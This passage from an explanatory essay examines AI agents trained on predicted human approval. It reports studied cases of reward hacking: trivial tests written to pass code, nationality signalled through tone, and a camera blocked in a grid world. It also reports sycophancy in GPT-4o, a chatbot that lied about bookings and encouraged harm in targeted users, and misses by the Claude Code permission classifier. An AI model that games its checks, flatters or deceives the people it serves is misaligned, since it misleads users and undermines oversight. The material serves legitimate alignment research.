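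However, a forecast from the nineteen forecasters cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand herself. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports that each unit of money spent on forecasters returned 72% as much as paying her directly. Together, these figures imply that the forecasters supplied a little under 90% of the information at 120% of the price. Most of the benefit came from the first two forecasts on each question, so a smaller group might have been good value. A learned predictor has a bigger advantage, because each additional prediction costs almost nothing after training.

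The trial is also a weaker test of rare evaluation than its design suggests, because Van Nostrand examined eight of the ten claims. Before reaching her conclusions, she read the forecasters' sources and arguments, with their opinions removed, so the forecasters may have predicted those conclusions partly by influencing what she read.

The organisers raised a more general worry that the most important questions may be the hardest to hand to forecasters. A company's predictor might handle valves and paper clips perfectly but do badly on the contracts that justify a five-hour review.

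### When deliberation turns up something new

Gooen's *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* discusses how to divide a budget between predictors and evaluators, and suggests that the evaluators' share can be small. As the title indicates, this works best when the evaluation adds little that is new. That is sensible for a forecasting contest, but it limits what a predictor can replace, because people often deliberate to find out something nobody knew at the start.

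Suppose 1,000 contracts look identical on paper, but in 100 of them the supplier is about to go bankrupt. The manager discovers this by phoning each supplier's other customers, and rates those 100 contracts 0 and the rest 1. A perfectly trained predictor that sees only the paperwork will give every contract 0.9, which is the correct average. The agent therefore signs all 1,000, while the manager would have rejected 100. Training on more of the manager's reviews can't help, because the paperwork doesn't show which suppliers are about to go bankrupt.

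Here the agent has to do some of the deliberating itself. Current language models can search for information and check it before they answer, at a fraction of the cost of five human hours. FutureSearch, a company that works on AI forecasting, used such agents to find out how forecasting questions had turned out. The agents struggled to show that something had *not* happened, especially with obscure official events, where finding no search results proves little. A purchasing agent would have the same difficulty establishing that a supplier faces no lawsuits. Quality also depended heavily on the model. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 looked up archived copies of web pages to verify data, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept the short extracts in search results without checking them.

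In other cases, the decisive fact is in the paperwork, but the predictor has never learned that it matters. Suppose one order in 10,000 contains a clause that lets the supplier triple the price after six months. Anyone would approve the order at a glance but reject it after studying the contract for five hours. There would be about 100 such orders a year, but a random sample of 1,000 reviews would have about a 90% chance of including none of them.

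Ought wanted predictors that recognise unfamiliar situations and then ask a person or do something known to be safe. This works if an order looks unusual, such as one from a new country or for a new kind of product. But an order with the price clause may look like thousands that the manager has approved. A predictor that learned from those approvals would probably rate it highly and not ask a person.

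## Does acting on predicted approval lead the agent to exploit the predictor or influence the person?

A predictor that overrates a few orders can do more harm than you would expect from its average error, because the agent compares the offers and takes the one with the highest predicted approval. This favours offers that the predictor overrates, so the agent can exploit the predictor's errors without intending to. A separate danger is that the agent gets better ratings by influencing the manager. Comparing predictions with real ratings can expose an exploited error but not influence, because a manager the agent has influenced gives ratings that match the predictions.

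### Picking the best of many predictions

Suppose the purchasing agent has 100 offers for the same valves, and the manager would rate every one of them 0.70. The approval predictor is right on average, but it has a random error on each offer, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the offer the agent picks has a predicted approval of about

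0.70 + 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.95

although the manager would still rate it 0.70. The predictor is unbiased on a typical offer. The bias comes from the choice, since the agent picks whichever offer has the most flattering error.

Whether the company notices depends on which offers the manager rates. If the manager rates 1,000 offers drawn at random from all those the agent considered, the predictions and the ratings both average 0.70, which hides the problem. If the manager instead rates orders that the agent placed, the predictions average 0.95 and the ratings 0.70, a gap large enough to show up in ten reviews. Christiano's coin avoids this problem because it selects from the decisions the agent actually makes. Ratings of random offers are still useful because the agent rarely picks an offer that the predictor underrates, so reviews of placed orders seldom correct that kind of mistake.

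In this example the agent's choice does no damage, because all the offers are equally good. For offers that differ, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a high prediction is real. If the true ratings X and the errors Z are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero, an offer with predicted approval x has an expected true rating of

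E[X] + (x − E[X]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 for the true ratings and 0.10 for the prediction errors. Then, on average, only a fifth of any predicted advantage is real. The best-looking of 100 offers has a predicted approval of about 0.98 and a true rating of about 0.76. That is still better than a random offer, and under these assumptions comparing more offers always helps a little.

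Searching becomes harmful when a few offers have much larger errors than the rest. Suppose 1 offer in 1,000 combines a very low price with the price-tripling clause from the earlier example. The predictor rates these offers above all others, but the manager would rate them 0.20. With the other offers as before, the results are:

| Offers compared for each order | Orders with the clause | Average true rating |
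|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.41 |

Comparing ten offers is better than taking the first one, but comparing 1,000 is far worse than either, which is a small example of over-optimization. Comparing more offers also makes the failure easier to find. If the agent compares 100 offers each time, about 95 of the manager's 1,000 reviews will be of orders with the clause, whereas about one in 1,000 random offers would have it. Sampled checks are therefore a good way to catch this problem, as long as the manager recognises the clause.

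One defender of approval-directed agents has argued that they should fail gracefully, because errors in a predictor that only recommends each step would almost certainly not produce behaviour directed against human interests. The table supports this for an agent that compares a handful of offers. But an agent that compares thousands will find the clause that misleads the predictor, even if nobody wrote it for that purpose.

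The company could also make the agent search less hard. Under a rule called *quantilization*, the agent would pick at random from the tenth of offers that the predictor rates highest. Offers with the clause could then make up at most about 1% of its orders, however highly the predictor rated them. But the agent would usually miss the best offer, and it is hard to know in advance how large a share of the offers it should pick from.

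### How far can one optimize against a learned predictor?

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization in language models. They needed too many ratings to pay people for them, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized versions of GPT-3 against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n* (generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest). As optimization continued, the large model's scores for the answers rose and then fell, while the proxy's scores kept rising.

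The researchers measured the amount of optimization by the *KL divergence*, which expresses how far a model's answers have moved from those it gave originally. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true score under best-of-n closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α sets the early gain and β how quickly over-optimization eats into it. The score peaks when d is α/(2β). For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly, from about 3.6 at n = 100 to 5.9 at n = 1,000. The formula was more than a description of old data: Gao and colleagues chose it from results up to n = 1,000, and it then held up in a test that went to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

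More data and larger proxies gave better true scores, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A company that collects 1,000 ratings a year may still have enough, because current models start with much more knowledge and can learn a task from fewer labels.

The problem persists without a separate predictor. Some newer methods train a model directly on people's comparisons without building a reward model first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4 judging quality.

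The amount of feedback limits how much optimization is worthwhile, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show. They prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that a system optimized with the help of M comparisons can gain at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

over the original system. Here σ is the standard deviation of the true ratings, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given question. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the comparisons have no more to offer, and further optimization risks doing harm. If p is 1, the limit is about 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ for 1,000,000, so a thousand times as much feedback raises it by only 38%. This is good news for an agent that rarely asks, because a small number of ratings supports much of the possible gain. It is bad news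 for anyone who hopes to permit much harder optimization by collecting more ratings.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained much smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each question. The best true score grew about as slowly as predicted, even with a third of the labels randomly reversed. For the smallest proxy, a logarithm fitted the results about as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They used the proxies only to select among finished answers, and left for future work any tests with human raters or with models trained against a proxy.

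The most practical remedy is still to collect new ratings of the optimized system's outputs, as Ye and Benton's repeated updates of their proxy suggest. But all of these experiments, including theirs, treated the judge as always right and gave the system no way to change the judge's standards.

### Influencing the person who rates

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski distinguished two ways an agent might corrupt its own evaluation. In the first, an agent that maximizes the output of a scoring program could edit the program so that it always gives high scores. Demski called this the easy problem of *wireheading*, which means getting reward by interfering with its source. The solution is for the agent to judge every plan with its current scoring program. That program gives a low score to a plan to rewrite it, so the agent doesn't carry out the plan.

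The hard problem arises when a person does the scoring, because an agent that maximizes that person's evaluation has a reason to deceive or manipulate them. Demski suggested that approval-directed agents could solve this in the same way, by judging each plan according to what the person would think of it now. The person, as they are today, would strongly disapprove of a plan to brainwash them.

Christiano made the related claim that an agent that maximizes its present prediction does not try to shape later ratings. Suppose the purchasing agent could get a supplier to send the manager an expensive gift, after which the manager would rate every order 0.05 higher. An agent that maximizes the sum of a year's 1,000 ratings would gain up to 50 points from the gift. An agent that maximizes predicted approval considers only how the manager would rate this order, including the gift. If the prediction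 reflects the manager's present views, the predicted rating is very low.

But the predictor trains on ratings that the manager gives later, after reading the agent's explanation of the order and possibly receiving the gift. It therefore learns the opinions of a manager whom the agent's action has already influenced. Suppose a good order gets a rating of 0.80, while a worse one that deserves 0.70 gets 0.85 because of a persuasive memo. After enough reviews of both kinds of order, the predictor will rate the worse one higher and the agent will place it, even though the agent never planned to change the manager's mind.

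Training on later ratings brings back part of the incentive to influence the person. The agent gains from any influence that raises that same order's rating, as the memo does. It still gains nothing from next year's higher ratings, unless training also credits today's action for them. To remove the remaining incentive, the company would need ratings that the action can't affect, such as ratings from a reviewer who never sees the agent's memo.

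A proposal called the *counterfactual oracle* blocks one particular kind of influence, that of a prediction on the thing it predicts. If the manager sees "predicted approval: 0.90" before rating an order, the rating will probably move towards 0.90. If the manager simply copied the number, every prediction would be correct, and training would have no way to tell a good predictor from a bad one. The counterfactual oracle learns only from episodes in which nobody saw its answer:

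1. The oracle writes down its answer.
2. A random event, which the oracle can't predict, occasionally hides the answer from everyone.
3. If the answer is hidden, the program waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it.
4. Otherwise, people read and use the answer, and it receives no score.

The oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer, so it can't improve its score by influencing its readers. Christiano's "human in the counterfactual loop" applies much the same idea to predictions of a person's judgment.

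The company can easily get part of this benefit by hiding the predicted approval during reviews, but the manager would still see which order the agent placed and why. In a stricter version, the program would hold the order and have the manager rate all four suppliers' offers without knowing which one the agent preferred. The memo then couldn't affect the rating, but the order would have to wait, and the manager would lose any help an honest explanation could have given. Even this version wouldn't undo the effect of earlier gifts or memos on the manager's general opinions.

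### MONA

In *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether short-sighted training removes the incentive to plan for later rewards. They name Christiano's approval-directed agents as an earlier proposal with a similar aim.

The method targets *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way that the designer wouldn't want. A *multi-step* reward hack needs at least two actions that are individually insufficient, such as disabling a sensor and then doing something the sensor would have caught. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans, because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it. MONA trains the agent to pick the action with the highest

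r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can see in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current situation, reward and approval, but not any later ones. In the purchasing example, it would have no reason to send a gift to improve next year's ratings, but it could still gain by writing a misleading memo about today's order.

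The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same right answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but scored poorly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but did better on the thorough tests.

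In the second environment, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through its tone. In one case, it summarized an applicant's finances neutrally when the applicant was Welsh, but warned that the "extremely low margin needs careful consideration" when the same applicant was English. Its decisions became much worse when the researchers swapped the nationality labels, which confirmed that it was using them. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as a model could without using nationality.

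The third environment was a small grid on which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. In the released data for one version of this experiment, the agent with ordinary training blocked the camera 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never did and completed the intended task 99.9% of the time. The researchers calculated the MONA agent's approval from a policy that already behaved correctly, which made the overseer nearly ideal. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed to look more than one step ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise it succeeded without blocking the camera over a range of horizons.

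### Approval that depends on results

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In a variation of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from the agent's summary, and the quality of that decision determined the agent's approval. The agent soon learned to steer the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality influenced the decisions again.

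The purchasing agent can develop this problem if the manager rates orders after seeing how they turned out. Approval then depends on results, and the agent may find ways to make results look good by means the manager doesn't understand. Rating each order by what the agent knew when it placed it, which we recommended earlier to get the stakes right, also helps here.

A strong approval predictor could also reintroduce the problem. Farquhar and colleagues warn against having the overseer rely on a more powerful forecaster, such as a prediction market. In the loan example, traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly expect a high reward, and raise the approval without anyone telling the overseer why. A predictor trained on ratings given in hindsight is such a forecaster. It may learn that a certain type of memo leads to high ratings long before the manager understands how.

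### What MONA costs

If the overseer rates actions only by foresight, the agent can't learn strategies whose value the overseer fails to see. The standard example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and MONA would have had great difficulty finding it. MONA does allow some improvement on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each resulting situation, the agent will earn at least as much reward as the expert, because the agent picks the best next step and the expert may not.

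MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming environment, the model could still have written code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The designer must therefore keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which might severely restrict a very capable system. Even without an incentive to hack, an agent may stumble on a hack or have learned one elsewhere.

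In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for systems of the time, because monitoring could still detect most reward hacking. Critics questioned whether developers would know when to switch to it. They argued that developers who can see the damage from long-term optimization can fix it in easier ways, and those who can't see it will be reluctant to accept worse measured performance to prevent it. This is a fair objection to relying on MONA as a commercial choice, but it doesn't count against the experimental results.

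Most of MONA's overseers were more reliable than a predictor trained on a few ratings would be. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the overseer in the grid environment with a learned one. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to the camera-blocking behaviour, and the approval was the difference between the two. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

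This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. An agent that mostly fails at its task has few opportunities to cheat, and Heath trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original. The classifiers also learned from examples where someone had already identified the camera-blocking, whereas MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody can identify. We don't yet know whether a predictor trained on a principal's occasional ratings can make MONA both safe and useful.

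### Pride and the imagined judge

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, defended predicted approval on different grounds in March 2026. He rejects the training methods Christiano built around the idea, but thinks the idea may still work because something like it already works in people.

In Byrnes's example, Alex takes pride in being honest and admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, but he wouldn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. The trick might please the real Hugh later, but Alex judges the plan now by imagining Hugh's reaction, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. This is Demski's solution to the hard problem of wireheading, with the imagined Hugh as the present evaluator. Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain has an innate reward for such imagined approval.

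The example shows at most that such a mechanism is possible. Many people deceive those they admire, and Byrnes acknowledges that Alex might too. One reader objected that people in fields such as philosophy seem to seek the approval of real colleagues, and that nothing corrects an imagined judge whose opinions drift away from what is good. Byrnes replied that he is interested in whether brains can work this way at all, even if only rarely.

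He also describes two problems, which he credits to Demski and says he doesn't know how to solve. The first is that an AI system would need billions or trillions of judgments of possible plans, far more than a person could make, so it must consult a learned substitute that will sometimes differ from the real person. Consulting the imagined Hugh protects the real one from manipulation, but a search through enough plans will find some that only the imagined Hugh would approve of. Sampled checks help here because they supply the correction from a real person that the reader thought was missing.

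The second problem is that the principal's judgment limits the agent's competence, as Christiano acknowledged. Byrnes imagines an AI system inventing nanotechnology that has to decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase is made up, but neither a human supervisor nor a faithful copy of one would know what to think of the real equivalent.

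## What have chatbots that learn from sparse user ratings shown?

Chatbot companies already train their products on predicted approval. Users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart button, but they rate only a tiny share of answers. The company trains an approval predictor on these ratings, then trains the chatbot to write answers that the predictor scores highly. The ratings differ from Christiano's sampled checks in who picks the answers to rate, how long a rating takes, and what it measures.

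### Who presses the button

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's developers use. Over nine weeks, 372 developers sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. Users of Meta's chatbot give a heart, called a Love, to about 0.1% of its messages, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback, such as a written "thank you", in only 1.25% of user messages, because satisfied users often just leave.

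A rate of 0.1% matches the purchasing company's sampling rate, and with millions of users it produces plenty of ratings. But the users choose which answers get rated. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers satisfy the user, 0.2% of satisfied users press thumbs-up, and 2% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. A million answers then produce 1,800 thumbs-up and 2,000 thumbs-down, so fewer than half of the ratings are positive. Ten million answers would give the same misleading share. If a new version's warmer tone makes satisfied users twice as likely to press thumbs-up, the positive share rises to 64%, although no more users are satisfied.

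A chatbot company doesn't know how likely each user was to press the rating button, so it can't correct for uneven selection the way an auditor who samples items by price can. The auditor knows each item's chance of being picked.

The ratings are also quick, whereas Christiano wanted the rating a person would give after hours of thought. A user can press the button before trying the advice or checking the facts. Users also rate their satisfaction, which may have little to do with the quality of the answer. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

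### Meta's Love reactions

Han and colleagues trained a predictor on a million messages to estimate the chance that a user would give a message a Love. It scored a message that got a Love higher than one that didn't about 85% of the time. Across ten new versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to earn Loves, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real Loves.

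The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot to score well on helpfulness and safety, with different weights on predicted Loves. They tested all three on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version:

| | No weight on Loves | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in predicted Loves | – | +18% | +33% |
| Change in real Loves | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
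| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Even the 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 Loves per million messages to 1,280. The chatbot mostly became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual company.

It also learned to say goodbye. Users often give a Love to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained for Loves asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the high weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it replied to one user's repeated gibberish with a warm goodbye each time. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking.

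Comparing the predictions with real presses would not have exposed this problem. Users did press the heart more often, as predicted, and although the real increases were somewhat smaller than the predicted ones, the differences are within the test's margin of error. The chatbot still became less helpful by another measure, which also came from a learned model, trained on expert comparisons. By the formula for comparisons given earlier, a gap of 0.25 means that an expert would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time, so the loss was modest.

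Loves contain some useful information. New users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week or two later, though this is only a correlation. Han and colleagues found that their predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. They considered it useful only for tone and style, and recommended using it alongside separate checks for accuracy and safety.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

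OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, agreed with them when it shouldn't have, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

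In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including some to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses.

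OpenAI had direct knowledge of what it had changed and what its tests had shown before the launch. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style. The company launched the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

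The cause of the sycophancy is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed. It believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. These are reasonable inferences from people who knew the system well, but neither account describes the obvious experiment of training the same update without the thumbs reward and comparing the results. The episode is therefore good evidence that a model can please users in a trial and still be unfit to release, but weaker evidence that training on thumbs ratings caused the problem.

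*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a collection of reactions, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe, who called it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new models early and comment on them. It also promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. In this episode, the expert testers came closest to being a principal who deliberates. They noticed a problem that didn't show up in users' ratings, but they couldn't say exactly what it was, and they hadn't examined a random sample of conversations.

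### When users reward what harms them

Simulations had already suggested that a chatbot could learn much worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to play users who gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and repeatedly trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on those ratings. Although the chatbot had already had ordinary safety training, it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told users that their booking had gone through. It also encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because they rewarded it for doing so.

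In one version, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background details and gave them harmful encouragement, while it treated everyone else properly. The other 98% of users never saw the harmful answers, so their ratings didn't discourage the behaviour. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it. A random sample of 1,000 real conversations would include about 20 with the affected users, so a careful reviewer would have a good chance of noticing.

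Attempts to prevent the problem only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data helped little in the conversations about drugs and theft, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

All of this depends on simulated users who rewarded being misled. Williams and colleagues considered it plausible that a small minority of real people would do the same. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) has since provided evidence from real ratings. The researchers used a model to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values.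 Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these than to the average conversation.

The ratings also depended on whether users had noticed the harm. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They gave much lower ratings when they had acted on the chatbot's words in a way that didn't reflect their values, such as by sending a message it had drafted, probably because many had already expressed regret. This suggests that later ratings would correct some of the errors in quick ones, but only if users find out that something went wrong.

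Users never saw a safer answer to the same question, so the study can't show that they preferred the risky ones. Severe cases were also rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate set of 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues also tested a predictor trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking the answers it scored highest did not much change how common harmful answers were.

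### Do people generally prefer agreement?

It would be easy to conclude that any human feedback teaches a chatbot to flatter. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that this is too simple. They examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot answers, and used a model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user. They then calculated how often people chose the more agreeable answer, minus how often they chose the less agreeable one:

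| People choosing | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Annotators from five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and in all three collections the most common result was that both answers agreed equally. Much of the preference was reasonable, since people should prefer agreement when the user is right. But when the user made an invalid moral claim, visitors to the public site clearly favoured agreement, while the annotators slightly favoured pushback. The collections contain different conversations, so the difference may not be due only to who was rating. The difference does suggest that a company can reduce the problem by choosing its raters and instructions carefully, which it can't do when users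 decide whether to rate an answer.

A weak preference can have a large effect after training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a formal result that optimizing against a learned reward can amplify biases in the data it was learned from. Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, without any further training. This gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion that the other changes in its April update mattered too.

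### Classifiers that give permission for the user

Coding agents are a second deployed case. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask the user by default before running most commands. In its newer *auto mode*, a separate model estimates whether the user has authorised each potentially harmful command, and blocks those it judges unauthorised. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. It therefore asks users about commands only after the model has blocked something, and doesn't ask them to review a random sample of the commands the model allowed.

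Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the classifier's error rates from before the wider release. In a set of 10,000 real commands from the company's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17% of 52 real commands that went beyond what the user wanted, though with so few examples the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

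In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. Including the explanations and the results of earlier commands made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised commands. This is practical evidence for hiding the purchasing agent's memo from the manager during reviews.

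*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear. It found a much higher miss rate, partly because auto mode lets the agent edit project files without any check. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary, gives that rate as 81%. This doesn't contradict the 17%, because the researchers chose unusually difficult cases.

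The classifier looks good compared with real users. In the experiment described earlier, the 1,053 paid testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, and the testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. By these figures, the classifier and the tester agreed on only 247 commands, less than a quarter of the total.

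This classifier would be a poor predictor of what users click. One that approved every command would have matched the testers 86% of the time. The low agreement is a good sign only because the researchers knew independently that the commands were dangerous. A company that trained a classifier on users' clicks would teach it to repeat the mistakes of inattentive users.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. Plans may contain more to object to. The difference could also arise because people judge better when the agent asks them about fewer and more important things, which is part of the case for rare checks.

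### What a random check would add

All of these cases test predictions of quick approval or permission, and most of the ratings come from people who chose to give them. None tests the checks Christiano proposed, which are made at random and after deliberation. The failures therefore show what to expect from training on button presses, but they are much weaker evidence of how an agent trained on Christiano's checks would behave.

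A large company could afford such a test. In Meta's live trial, reviewers could have spent half an hour on each of 1,000 random answers from each version, or 1,500 hours in total. If their ratings varied as much as the purchasing manager's do, the test would detect a difference of about 0.02 between two versions on a scale from 0 to 1. About 28 of the sampled answers from the version with the high weight on Loves would contain "bye", compared with about 7 from the original, and the reviewers could judge whether those goodbyes made sense.

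Privacy is one obstacle, because most users don't expect a stranger to read their conversations. Sharma and colleagues used a tool to study conversations without reading the raw text. A reviewer may also not know what the user needed, or whether the advice worked. The company could instead ask randomly chosen users a week later how useful an answer had been. But if only a fifth replied, the results would again come from people who chose to respond.

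## What does the predictor say about actions its raters could not judge?

A reviewer who spends half an hour on a randomly chosen answer still records only their opinion of it. An action is *judgeable* if the principal can assess its merits correctly with the time and help available. Predicting the principal's rating of a judgeable action also predicts how good the action is. For other actions, the rating and the action's quality can differ, and the ratings may not determine which of the two the approval predictor has learned to predict.

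### Two predictors that fit the same ratings

Suppose the purchasing company signs three kinds of contract. Fair ones deserve a rating of 0.90, plainly overpriced ones deserve 0.20, and the manager rates both correctly. The third kind looks fair but contains a pricing formula that will double the cost within two years. Nobody at the company could work out the formula's effect in a month, whereas five hours of study would reveal the price-tripling clause from the earlier example. The manager therefore rates the third kind 0.90, although it deserves 0.20.

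Now compare two predictors. One predicts what the manager would say, and the other predicts what the contract deserves. In a random sample of 1,000 reviewed contracts, they might do as follows:

| Kind of contract | Reviews | Manager's rating | Predictor of ratings | Predictor of merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 800 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Plainly overpriced | 150 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hidden formula | 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

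If the company trains only on the 950 judgeable contracts, both predictors have an error of zero and the data gives no reason to prefer either. The other 50 ratings break the tie in the wrong direction. The predictor of ratings still makes no errors, while the predictor of merit is off by 0.70 on each of the 50, for a mean squared error of

50 × 0.70² / 1,000 = 0.0245

Training lowers this error by pushing the predictor towards the manager's mistake.

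Very few ratings of contracts with the formula are needed to favour the predictor of ratings over the predictor of merit. Suppose the manager's ratings of similar contracts have a standard deviation of 0.20. The two predictions differ by 0.70, so by Bayes' rule a typical rating of a contract with the formula multiplies the odds in favour of the predictor of ratings by about exp(0.70² / (2 × 0.20²)), or 460. Even if the odds began at 1,000 to 1 for the predictor of merit, two such ratings would reverse them.

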